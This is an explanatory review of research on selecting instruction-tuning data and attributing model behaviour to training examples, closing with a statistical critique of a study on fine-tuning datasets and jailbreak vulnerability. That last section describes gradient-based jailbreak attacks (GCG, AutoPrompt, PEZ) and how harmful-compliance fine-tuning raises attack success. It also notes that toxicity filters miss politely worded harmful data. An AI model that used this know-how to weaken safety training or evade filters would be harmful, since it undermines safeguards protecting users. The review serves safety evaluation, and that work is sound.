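Li and colleagues built training sets from 117,000 prompts, varying the diversity of topics, finer-grained tags and individual tokens. They varied the diversity of instructions and responses separately, from the lowest level they could achieve to the highest. A language model judged each fine-tuned model's answers against those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples.

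The effect of diversity depended on its type and on whether it was in the instructions or the responses. Going from the least to the most diverse response tokens raised the fitted score by about 5 points with 10,000 examples and 10 points with 30,000. More diverse instruction topics added only 1 to 2 points, and more diverse instruction tokens lowered the score by 5 points at the smallest dataset size. The table reports Pearson correlations for the sets of 10,000 examples. For instructions, the correlation between entropy and score was only 0.04. Measuring the diversity of the whole text would therefore mix a useful signal from the responses with a useless one from the instructions.

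Response length had the strongest correlation of all, so the apparent effect of diversity might have been due to length. Li and colleagues repeated the token experiment with all responses close to 500 tokens, and scores still rose with diversity. The pattern also appeared with Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-8B. But when they varied the diversity of words instead of the model's own tokens, they found no clear positive relationship. The correlations may also be higher than a developer would see in practice, because the least diverse sets were deliberately extreme and real candidates usually differ less.

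Zhu and colleagues measured diversity with distinct-5 and performance with the loss on human-written text. They tested two tasks, answering questions about long documents and completing short stories, with about 30,000 training examples for each. More diverse generated sets generally gave a lower loss, but none did as well as human-written data. This was true even for the stories, where the generated text was more diverse than the human text. The generated stories differed from the human ones, and the most diverse set differed the most. A diversity score doesn't measure whether the variety is relevant to the task.

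The effect of diversity also depended on model size. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the question-answering experiment with fewer questions per document, the smallest model got worse as diversity increased, while the 1-billion-parameter model improved and then got worse.

Schaffelder and Gatt had language models answer the same prompts that people had answered for the Dolly dataset, then studied how fine-tuning changed models' writing and judgments rather than their benchmark scores. Models trained on answers from several sources predicted human text better than models trained on answers from one, and were less biased toward their own writing. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model favored its own summaries by 0.26 on a scale where 0 means no preference. Training on answers from one source reduced this bias to 0.19, training on several sources reduced it to 0.16, and training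 on human answers removed it. Schaffelder and Gatt caution that mixing sources also mixes writing styles and safety training, so they can't attribute these effects to diversity alone.

### Why random selection is hard to beat

The random-selection baseline is a model trained with the same recipe on the same number of examples, drawn at random from the same pool. Random selection takes almost no work, and a large random sample contains each kind of example in roughly the same proportion as the pool. A selection method has to beat this baseline by enough to justify the work it requires.

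A selection method that beats one random draw by two points may have done so by chance, so comparing it with a single draw isn't enough. Xia and colleagues drew 10,000 examples five times from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of about a million instructions, and fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on each draw. The models' average scores ranged from 57.0 to 59.3. The spread can be much wider on a single test. Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on five random draws from another dataset, solved between 53% and 60% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school math.

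Beating the full dataset is an even weaker test of a selection method. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) proposes a selection method and reports that models trained on 10% of the data did better than models trained on all of it in nearly every evaluation. In Diddee and Ippolito's experiments, random subsets also often beat the full dataset.

### The 2024 retests

Xia and colleagues tested six methods of selecting training data on two large pools, OpenHermes 2.5 and about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a record of real users talking to ChatGPT. Four methods scored the quality of single examples: IFD, SelectIT, the model's loss, and a gradient-based influence method called LESS. The other two selected for diversity. DiverseEvol adds examples whose embeddings are far from those already chosen, and ZIP picks text that compresses poorly because it has little repetition.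 Each method chose 10,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B, and the researchers tested the resulting models on reasoning, math, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following.

The study compared each method with the five random draws using a one-sided Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the scores from both groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. None of the 24 tests was significant, with p-values from 0.30 to 0.92. But the tests pooled scores from tasks on which the models got from about 30% to over 80%. An improvement of two points on every task would barely change the ranking, so the p-values are weak evidence that the methods don't work.

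The average scores are more informative. A method no different from random selection would beat all five random draws in about one of every six comparisons, or 4 of 24, and fall below all five equally often. The methods beat all five draws in 5 comparisons and fell below all five in 10. Diversity methods produced 4 of those 5 better results, though they account for only 8 of the 24 comparisons.

Xia and colleagues then made the quality methods' selections more diverse by grouping the OpenHermes examples into clusters and taking the highest-scoring ones from each. This raised the average for loss-based selection by 4.9 points on Llama 3 and 3.2 on Qwen2. The other methods' averages changed less, and two of the eight averages fell. Even with clustering, all eight were below the average of the random draws.

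Diddee and Ippolito covered more datasets but only one model, LLaMA-7B. They applied AlpaGasus, DEITA, IFD and a rule that keeps the longest responses to four instruction datasets, choosing up to 10,000 examples. They tested each of the more than 60 resulting configurations on four benchmarks. They used three random draws and no formal significance test. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two answers is better, only DEITA consistently beat random selection.

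Results at one dataset size did not reliably predict results at another. IFD was the best method on AlpacaEval with 5,000 examples from Dolly and the worst with 10,000. Results also depended on the benchmark. Scores on AlpacaEval were only weakly related to scores on IFEval, which checks whether answers meet explicit requirements, and at the largest size the relationship was almost negative. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive on a wider set of tests.

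Scoring the data can also cost more than training on all of it. Diddee and Ippolito estimated that for the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, calculating IFD would cost $111 and running DEITA would cost $34, while fine-tuning on the entire dataset would cost $16.

### Larger pools

Many data selection papers use much smaller pools than developers of instruction-tuned models do. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) selected from 5.8 million examples collected for TÜLU 2, an openly documented family of models. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B after training on 326,000 selected examples.

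| Selection method | Average over seven tests | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| IFD | 35.7 | 57.4 |
| Highest perplexity | 36.6 | 5.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 41.3 | 20.7 |
| Random | 44.5 | 33.9 |
| Embeddings (NV-Embed) | 45.3 | 17.9 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 47.5 | 43.2 |
| Embeddings (GTR) | 48.0 | 35.7 |
| TÜLU 2's human-chosen mixture | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 | 45.6 |

IFD had the lowest average but the highest AlpacaEval score in the table. A reading-comprehension test lowered its average the most. IFD scored 17 on that test, while balanced random selection scored 88. A developer who tested only chat would have concluded that IFD worked very well.

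The best method, RDS+, selects training examples similar to a small set of example queries from the tasks the developer cares about. It runs each training example and query through the starting model and averages the activations of the last layer, giving more weight to later tokens. It then cycles through the queries, each time picking the most similar training example not yet picked. A model trained on 326,000 examples selected this way, about 6% of the pool, performed as well as one trained on the whole pool.

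The comparison favors RDS+ and the embedding methods because they used example queries from the tests, while IFD and perplexity used no information about the tests. When Ivison and colleagues replaced those queries with general conversations from WildChat, the average for RDS+ fell to 47.8, almost the same as for balanced random selection. They also trained only one model for each scoring method, compared with three for each random baseline, so differences of a point or less mean little.

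### Coverage instead of difficulty

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) retested five measures of difficulty, including perplexity and the model's confidence in the correct answer. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on subsets containing 1% to 75% of each of three multiple-choice datasets. Random selection was consistently competitive with these measures and often the best.

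Their explanation is that hard examples resemble one another, so choosing them leaves out much of the dataset. To measure this, they sorted the examples into clusters by embedding and compared each cluster's share of the selection with its share of the full dataset. Accuracy tended to fall as the mismatch grew, with Spearman correlations between −0.71 and −0.90 for the six combinations of model and dataset. These correlations probably overstate the effect of the mismatch, because they combine selections of different sizes. A selection containing 75% of a dataset can't differ much from the whole, and it would also give higher accuracy because it is larger.

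A better test is to select for coverage directly. Pandia and colleagues grouped the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples, then took one example from each. On the three multiple-choice datasets, this did about as well as random selection. They then tried it on 50,000 examples from the much more varied TÜLU 3 mixture, using OLMo 2 7B and three benchmarks at five selection sizes. Selecting for coverage did better than random selection in 11 of the 15 comparisons, worse in 3 and equally well in 1.

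The gains on MMLU were consistent but small, at 0.2 to 1.4 points. The gains on HumanEval, a coding test, are harder to interpret because chance alone can evidently move the score by about five points. Random selection scored 36.5 with 5% of the data, 31.1 with 10% and 36.4 with 15%.

### When selection might help

Supporters of selection can reply that the scores had little chance to help in these retests, because a large random sample of decent data is already good. Scores should help more when the budget is small, the pool is noisy or the developer knows the target task.

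An experiment by Diddee and Ippolito gives some direct evidence that the selected examples are valuable. They removed every example that any of their four methods had chosen and trained models on random samples of the rest. In most evaluations, these models did worse than all the others. However, one of the four methods chose the longest responses, so the remaining data also had fewer long ones.

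Selecting examples by difficulty also works poorly when the budget is small. When Pandia and colleagues chose 500 examples from TÜLU 3, the model trained on those with the highest perplexity scored 11.5 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, while the model trained on a random sample scored 47.4. The most difficult examples may all have been of a few unusual kinds, which would matter most in a small dataset with few other examples to balance them.

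The evidence on noisy pools is more favorable. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports that its own method had the best average in every setting, ahead of random selection, IFD, SelectIT and ZIP, and that its gains were largest on noisier pools. In the retest by Xia and colleagues, four of the five wins over all the random draws came from WildChat, the noisier of the two pools. But three of those four wins went to diversity methods, and IFD and perplexity did badly on the TÜLU 2 pool, which was also of mixed quality. If a few sources dominate the pool, drawing equally from each source is a remedy that takes less compute, and it raised the random baseline of Ivison and colleagues by three points.

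Knowing the target task helps more reliably, though not always. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) compared RDS+, embeddings and gradients as measures of similarity on five tasks, mainly with Llama 2 7B. For each measure, they ranked the pool by similarity to example queries, divided it into ten bands, and trained a model on 500 examples from each band. If a measure predicts well, the closest band should give the lowest loss on the queries and the farthest band the highest. Only gradient similarity followed this pattern reliably. With RDS+ on BBH, the farthest band gave the lowest loss.

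Targeted selection usually beat random selection when few examples were selected, but random selection often caught up as the number grew toward 10,000. Nayak and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions about the loss, that an upper limit on the advantage of targeted selection shrinks as more examples are selected. Ivison and colleagues, who had a much larger pool, found that RDS+ beat balanced random selection at every size they tested. When they counted the compute needed to scan the pool, however, RDS+ was more efficient only at about 326,000 examples or more, because scanning takes the same compute however many examples a developer keeps.

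Selecting data with queries for one kind of behavior can also damage another that the queries do not represent. Ivison and colleagues used RDS+ to select 939,000 examples for Llama 3.1 8B. With queries from the seven tests, the model averaged 76.1, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection. With queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat requests, the average fell to 67.3. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 80.2 to 84.5, but its reading-comprehension score fell from 90.2 to 66.3.

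## What do influence estimates predict?

An influence estimate approximates how a model's output would change if one training example had more weight or were missing. This is close to what a developer wants to know. In experiments by Nayak and colleagues, a simplified influence estimate was the only similarity measure that reliably ranked groups of examples by usefulness. The best influence methods can predict almost exactly what would happen if a training run had left out 1% of its data, but they require the finished run and become less accurate as more of the data changes. Methods practical for large language models are much less accurate, and a simple word search sometimes does as well or better.

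### How to derive the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied an old statistical tool to machine learning. It starts from the question of how a trained model would change if one example counted slightly more. Training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss over *n* examples. If example *z* gets a small extra weight ε, training instead minimizes

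(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ) + ε *L*(*z*, θ)

At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. The extra term adds ε∇*L*(*z*) to the gradient, so the weights have to shift until the rest of the gradient cancels it. For a small shift, the gradient of the average loss changes by *H* times the shift, where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The two changes cancel when *H* × shift = −ε∇*L*(*z*), so the weights shift by −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*) per unit of ε. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the influence function:

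influence of *z* on the test loss = −∇*L*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Each example starts with a weight of 1/*n*, so removing *z* means setting ε to −1/*n*. Multiplying the influence by −1/*n* therefore gives the predicted change in test loss without retraining the model.

The term ∇*L*(*z*) gives the direction in which the example affects the weights, and ∇*L*(test) shows how much the test loss depends on each weight. The inverse Hessian accounts for all the other training examples. If moving a weight would sharply raise their loss, *H* is large in that direction and its inverse is small, so a single example can't move the weight far. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points. A single example can move a weight a long way if the other examples' loss hardly depends on it.

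They checked the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits by removing each of the 500 most influential examples in turn and retraining. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, which is true of that classifier but not of a language model. The Hessian of a language model with 7 billion weights would also have 49 quintillion entries, far too many to calculate. Because the formula uses the weights at the end of training, it is a tool for attribution. A developer who wants a forecast has to apply it to the starting model or after a short trial run, where the derivation no longer holds.

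### What the cheaper methods leave out

TracIn, a method from 2020, avoids the Hessian by considering one training step at a time. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate η, a step on example *z* moves the weights by −η∇*L*(*z*). The test loss then changes by about −η times the dot product of ∇*L*(*z*) and the gradient of the test loss. TracIn adds up these products, without the minus sign, over several checkpoints saved during training, so a high score means the example lowered the test loss. It leaves out how the change in weights affects later steps on other examples.

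*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapted TracIn to selecting instruction data. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each weight, so LESS replaces each training example's raw gradient with the step Adam would take. It also replaces the dot product with cosine similarity, which ignores gradient size. Short responses tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise dominate the selection.

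A made-up model with two weights shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the loss on the other examples curves sharply in the first weight and gently in the second, so that *H* has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse then has 0.25 and 4 on the diagonal. The test gradient is (2, 1), example A has gradient (3, −1) and example B has gradient (1, 2). For A, the dot product is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. With the inverse Hessian, it becomes 2 × 0.25 × 3 + 1 × 4 × (−1) = −2.5. In the table, a positive score means that the example lowers the test loss. The LESS row assumes that Adam has no past gradients to average, so it moves every weight by the same amount.

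| Score | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product (TracIn, one checkpoint) | 5 | 4 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity with Adam's step (LESS) | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| With the inverse Hessian | −2.5 | 8.5 |

TracIn correctly predicts that A would lower the test loss more than B on the next step. But by the end of training, the other examples have undone most of A's effect on the first weight. Its effect on the second weight remains and raises the test loss, so the loss would be lower without A. Like the influence function, LESS ranks B above A, but it still gives A a positive score.

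LESS depends on a short training run as well as the starting model. TracIn needs checkpoints from a training run, but those checkpoints depend on the training data, which the developer is supposed to choose using the scores. Xia, Malladi and colleagues avoid this problem by first doing a short LoRA run on a random 5% of the data. They calculate gradients at four checkpoints from that run and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They report that training on the highest-scoring 5% of examples often beat training on the whole pool of 270,000.

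### How to test a prediction by retraining

The most direct test of an influence method is to change the training data, retrain the model and compare the result with the prediction. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) turned this test into a standard measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), in *TRAK*. They drew 100 random halves of a training set, trained five models on each half and averaged the five outputs to reduce the effect of chance. The predicted output for a half is the sum of the influence scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual outputs over the 100 halves, averaged over many test examples.

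Suppose four training examples have scores of 3, 2, −1 and 0 for some output. The prediction is 5 for a model trained on the first two and −1 for a model trained on the last two. If the first model's actual output is higher, the method has ranked the two subsets correctly.

Plausible methods can fail this kind of test. Park and colleagues fitted reference scores directly to the outputs of many retrained image classifiers, then compared other methods' scores with them. The correlation was 0.00 for TracIn, 0.03 for an approximate influence function, and 0.26 for their own method, TRAK, which treats the network as a linear model of its gradients and compresses them with random projections. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) traces much of TRAK's error to the linear approximation, although TRAK's scores still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compressing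 the gradients too far can remove that separation. The paper's proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they don't apply to fine-tuned language models, which have far more parameters than examples.

Calculating influence more accurately can remove most of the error for small changes to the training data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the exact influence function by differentiating through every step of training. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA on instruction data and predicted its loss on MMLU questions after dropping a random 1% of the examples. MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the actual ones, whereas those from TRAK and EK-FAC were the wrong order of magnitude.

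Ilyas and Engstrom got this result by fixing the order of the examples and every other source of randomness, so they were predicting how one particular run would have ended with slightly different data. In ordinary training those choices vary, and no method can predict their effect from the data. The calculation takes three to five times as long as training for each output predicted. Accuracy also fell as they dropped more of the data, up to 20%, because the influence function is a linear approximation of an effect that isn't linear.

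Even a perfect LDS wouldn't show that a method can predict the effect of new data, because the test uses subsets of one dataset. It also measures only how well the method predicts the order of the outcomes. Gradient methods have a further limit, because they need an output that changes smoothly with the weights, such as the loss on a given answer. An attack success rate depends on a judge's verdict on generated text, so a researcher would have to replace it with something like the probability of one particular harmful reply.

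Most language-model studies use weaker tests because the LDS takes hundreds of training runs, and *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) considers it infeasible for larger models. The usual alternatives are to train on the highest-scoring examples, check whether the method finds harmful examples that the researchers planted, or check whether it ranks the documents stating a fact near the top. A method can pass all three tests without predicting how much any behavior will change.

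### Selecting and filtering data

DATE-LM is a benchmark that evaluates many attribution methods on the same tasks. In one task, Jiao and colleagues used each method to select examples from the Tülu 3 instruction data for a particular test, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the selection. They compared gradient methods with two simpler similarity measures, BM25 and Rep-Sim. BM25 is a search-engine formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. Rep-Sim, like RDS+, compares the model's activations.

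| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average of three) | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1 |
| Rep-Sim | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6 |
| Gradient similarity | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11 |

Both gradient methods scored below the random average on all three tests, despite using the most compute. The three random selections differed by 1 to 1.5 points on each test, so most of these gaps could be due to chance. Still, neither method showed the advantage that the LESS paper reported.

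The filtering task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Jiao and colleagues scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and below 0.01 for a random one. On Llama 3.1 8B, LESS scored 0.627 and Rep-Sim 0.989, but when the harmless data also contained refusals of harmful requests, they fell to 0.372 and 0.585. WildGuard, a classifier that judges the text directly, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. The similarity methods often confused safe refusals with unsafe answers because the two are similar in style, which is a problem for any filter that compares gradients with those of known harmful examples. Still, removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retraining made the model safer.

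### Finding where a model learned a fact

Results on tracing facts conflict more sharply. In DATE-LM, gradient methods generally beat BM25, a word search method, at finding the training examples that support a fact. For Pythia-1B, the 50 examples with the highest gradient similarity included 49% of the supporting examples, while BM25's top 50 included 31%. The advantage of gradients over activations shrank as models got larger, and on Llama 3.1 8B both scored 63%.

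Yu, Wang and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as made-up functions that always return the same value, so the model could only have learned them from the fine-tuning documents. They varied how many documents stated each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50, it found less than 10%, while EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. When irrelevant documents worded like the test questions were added, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. BM25 did well throughout.

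Word overlap explains much of the disagreement. The invented functions had unique names, so searching for a name found the right documents. Jiao and colleagues deliberately replaced names in the supporting text, for example Microsoft with Google, so that word search couldn't rely on them. Each benchmark therefore favors a different kind of method, and neither shows which would do better on a developer's own data.

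The benchmarks also define a right answer differently. On FTRACE-TREX, an older test of fact tracing, Park and colleagues found that BM25 was better than TRAK at retrieving the documents labeled as stating a fact. But when they retrained the model without the documents TRAK picked, it got more facts wrong than when they retrained it without the labeled ones, so a document can state a fact without being the reason the model gets it right.

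The gradient methods fail in some cases because tokens that a model already predicts with confidence add almost nothing to the gradient. Once the model has learned a fact, these include the tokens that state the fact, so the rest of the document outweighs them. Yu and colleagues corrected for this and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, the two changes together raised the share of correct documents found by a simple dot product of gradients from 1% to 100%. Across six methods, the average gain was 35 to 72 percentage points.

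The first of these changes also helped in a retraining test on FTRACE-TREX. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered factual accuracy by 8% with the original scores and by 40% with the corrected ones. Earlier benchmark results may therefore underestimate how well gradient-based methods can perform, although BM25 did not need a similar correction.

Methods with similar benchmark scores can also select different examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models and found almost no correlation between the rankings from gradients and those from embeddings. They suggest that the methods may still agree on which of two examples matters more, which could explain the similar benchmark scores. Their results support this only weakly, since one kind of method rarely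 exceeded 65% accuracy in predicting which of two examples another kind would rank higher, and chance is 50%.

### Do influential examples have the property in question?

A developer who asks which examples taught a model some behavior expects to see examples of that behavior. In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested whether influence estimates find such examples. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch, either on all the sentences or on only those without a given property. They kept the test items that only the model trained on all the sentences got right, then counted how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property. To isolate the property, they subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong version of the test item from its influence on the right one.

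| Property | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, in two sets of training data | 35% and 26% | Lower |

BM25 scores perfectly on reflexives because "himself" and "herself" are different words. Many of the influential sentences without the property were still related to it. For facts a model had learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. Someone reading those sentences would have trouble working out which fact the model had learned from them.

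A high score in this test doesn't mean the examples made much difference to the model. Influence methods did best on sentences like "There are few cars", but these represented the only grammatical property for which removing the sentences did little damage to the larger models, possibly because the filter had missed some. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once. They also studied pretraining, so the percentages may not apply to fine-tuning.

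### Why influences don't add up to a forecast

An obvious way to forecast a dataset's effect is to add up the influences of its examples. Park and colleagues point out that the influence function is additive by assumption, because it keeps only the first-order part of the effect. The second-order part, which it omits, has a term for every pair of examples. A dataset of 10,000 examples has about 50 million pairs, so interactions can matter even if each one is tiny.

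Repetition is the simplest interaction between documents. Suppose that each document stating a fact halves the chance that a model gets it wrong, starting from 100%. After ten documents, the model is right 99.9% of the time. Removing one lowers this to 99.8%, a drop of about 0.1 percentage points. Removing all ten would lower it by 99.9 points, but adding up the effects of removing each one alone gives only about 1 point. Estimates from the starting model are too high instead, because the first document adds 50 points, and multiplying that by ten gives 500.

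Examples about different things can also interact. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences about Warsaw, the model could start giving the right capital for the Czech Republic, because Warsaw no longer competed with Prague as an answer. The effects of poisoned data can likewise depend on the examples around it.

Forecasting a dataset's full effect means comparing the trained model with one that saw none of the data, or, in Ilyas and Engstrom's terms, dropping 100% of it. Their predictions were nearly perfect when they dropped 1% of the data and already worse at 20%, so their success with small changes doesn't carry over to whole datasets.

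A ranking also doesn't show whether the behavior will ever appear. If a developer ranks a collection of recipes by their influence on answers to harmful requests, some recipe will come first even if none has a meaningful effect. Only the size of the effect could show that the top recipe doesn't matter. Methods based on cosine similarity discard part of that information, so adding up their scores doesn't give a predicted change in loss.

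### How errors build up during training

Trajectory-based methods follow the training run step by step, so they don't have to assume that it reached a minimum. TracIn is the simplest. Fuller versions also calculate how each later step amplifies or shrinks an example's effect on the weights. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such a method predicts the result of leaving one example out of one update and then continuing the run as before.

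The influence estimates had three sources of error. The method may assume plain gradient descent when the developer used AdamW, a common version of Adam. It also approximates the effect of each update as linear. Finally, rounding and small hardware differences add a little noise. The table gives Spearman correlations between predicted and actual effects, before and after correcting the first error.

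| Model and data | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on WikiText | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B on Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B on Alpaca | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 1B on Alpaca | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Accounting for the optimizer roughly doubled the correlations, but on Llama the prediction was good only at a very low learning rate. Higher rates make each update larger, so the linear approximation is less accurate. The errors accumulate over the remaining steps. In tests on small image classifiers, predictions were almost perfect for examples used near the end of training and much worse for those used early. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. Its estimates had a correlation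 of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors, but they tested it only on the image classifiers.

The same pattern appeared when they used the scores to choose training data. Looking a few steps ahead during the run, only two for Llama 3.2 1B, worked at least as well as scoring every example over a complete earlier run. Influence estimates of this kind are most reliable over a handful of updates, but a developer deciding whether to use a dataset needs to know what the model will be like after thousands.

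## Can the text of a dataset reveal a coming loss of safety?

Influence estimates start from a behavior the developer has already chosen, but fine-tuning can damage safety in ways nobody thought to test. Simple text statistics such as length, toxicity or similarity can distinguish openly harmful datasets from ordinary ones, but so can a person who reads a few examples. There is little evidence that these statistics can rank ordinary datasets by risk, and researchers have built datasets with nearly identical statistics and very different effects.

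### Six datasets and three attacks

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, looked for text statistics that are associated with a higher attack success rate. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA on six question-and-answer datasets. Four were ordinary datasets covering general instructions (Alpaca), electrical engineering, law and cybersecurity. The other two, from research on the defenses latent adversarial training (LAT) and circuit breaking (CB), pair harmful requests with answers that comply. Training stopped once the loss reached 1.3, to keep the amount of learning comparable.

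The researchers then tested each model on 80 harmful requests under three attacks, GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ. All three use the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that gets the model to comply. The table's last column gives results for 400 harmful requests sent without an attack, so it isn't comparable with the other columns.

| Fine-tuning set | Examples | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ | Average ASR | No attack |
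|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 13.8% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 18.8% | 17.0% |
| Engineering | 1,131 | 15.0% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 16.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Legal | 500 | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.7% | 17.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| LAT (harmful) | 4,948 | 35.0% | 50.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 57.0% |
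| CB (harmful) | 4,994 | 56.3% | 70.0% | 58.8% | 61.7% | 62.3% |

One harmful dataset more than doubled the average ASR, and the other more than tripled it. MMLU scores fell by at most 1.5 points, so the models still worked. The ordinary datasets raised the average ASR by only 1.2 to 2.9 points. Each request counts for 1.25 points under a single attack, and the engineering and legal datasets differ by 4 successes out of 240. Under GCG, the model trained on legal data had four more successes than the starting model. It had three more on copyright requests, which were mostly for song lyrics and passages from novels, two more on manipulation, and one fewer on cybercrime. Without an attack, no ordinary dataset added more than 3 successes in 400.

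These runs may also have changed the model too little to reveal a risk. In the first 50 steps, the harmful datasets changed the model's internal representations at least five times as much as any of the ordinary ones. Longer training on the legal or cybersecurity data might have done more damage.

### What the correlations are worth

Pandey and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation between ASR and each of 13 dataset statistics. Average response length had the strongest positive correlation, at 0.714. Toxicity had a correlation of 0.708 for prompts and 0.701 for responses. The responses' type-token ratio, a measure of lexical diversity, had a correlation of −0.714. The reported p-value for the 0.714 correlation is 0.00087, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation.

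That p-value comes from counting each dataset three times. A Spearman correlation ρ from *n* points converts to *t* = ρ√((*n* − 2)/(1 − ρ²)). Six datasets under three attacks give 18 points, so *t* is 4.08 and p is 0.00087, as reported. But for each dataset, all three attacks target the same fine-tuned model and the average response length is the same, so only six points are independent. With six points, *t* is 2.04 and p is about 0.11. Checking all 720 possible orderings, which is more accurate for so few points, gives a p-value of 0.14. Both six-point p-values are recalculated from the published correlation and do not appear in the paper. Pandey and colleagues kept the original p-values in the version they presented at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. With six datasets, a correlation has to reach 0.886 in absolute value to be significant at the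 5% level, and none of the 13 statistics has a correlation that strong.

A larger problem is that two of the six datasets are harmful by design. Suppose these two rank highest on both response length and ASR, in the same order, and length is unrelated to ASR among the other four. Averaged over every possible order of those four, the expected correlation is 0.714 (also a new calculation), the same as the reported value. The result is therefore what one would expect if harmful content caused all the loss of safety and happened to come in long answers. Among the ordinary datasets, longer responses did not go with a higher ASR. Responses averaged 46 tokens in the legal dataset, 56 in Alpaca and 65 in engineering, but ASR was highest for legal and lowest for engineering.

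Lexical diversity adds no information beyond response length, since the type-token ratio tends to fall as responses get longer. The legal dataset has the shortest responses and a ratio of 0.88, while CB has the longest, at 374 tokens, and a ratio of 0.64. The correlations for length and diversity are equal in size and opposite in sign, with the same p-value, so they probably reflect the same finding.

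Toxicity is more plausibly connected to harm, and the harmful datasets did score much higher, but their scores were still very low. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average response scored 0.020 in CB and 0.004 in Alpaca. With an average of 0.020, at most 4% of CB's responses can score above 0.5, so a filter set at that level would keep at least 96% of a dataset that tripled the model's ASR. The scores are probably low because toxicity classifiers detect abusive language, and a guide to fraud can be polite.

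Pandey and colleagues also ran a causal mediation analysis, which is meant to separate a statistic's direct effect from the effect it has by changing the model's representations. They interpret response toxicity as having a direct effect on ASR, but the p-value for that effect is 0.59. They also name prompt length as a key feature in their conclusion, although its correlation with ASR was only −0.246 and not significant. The analysis can't remove the confounding either, since harmful content affects the text statistics, the representations and the ASR.

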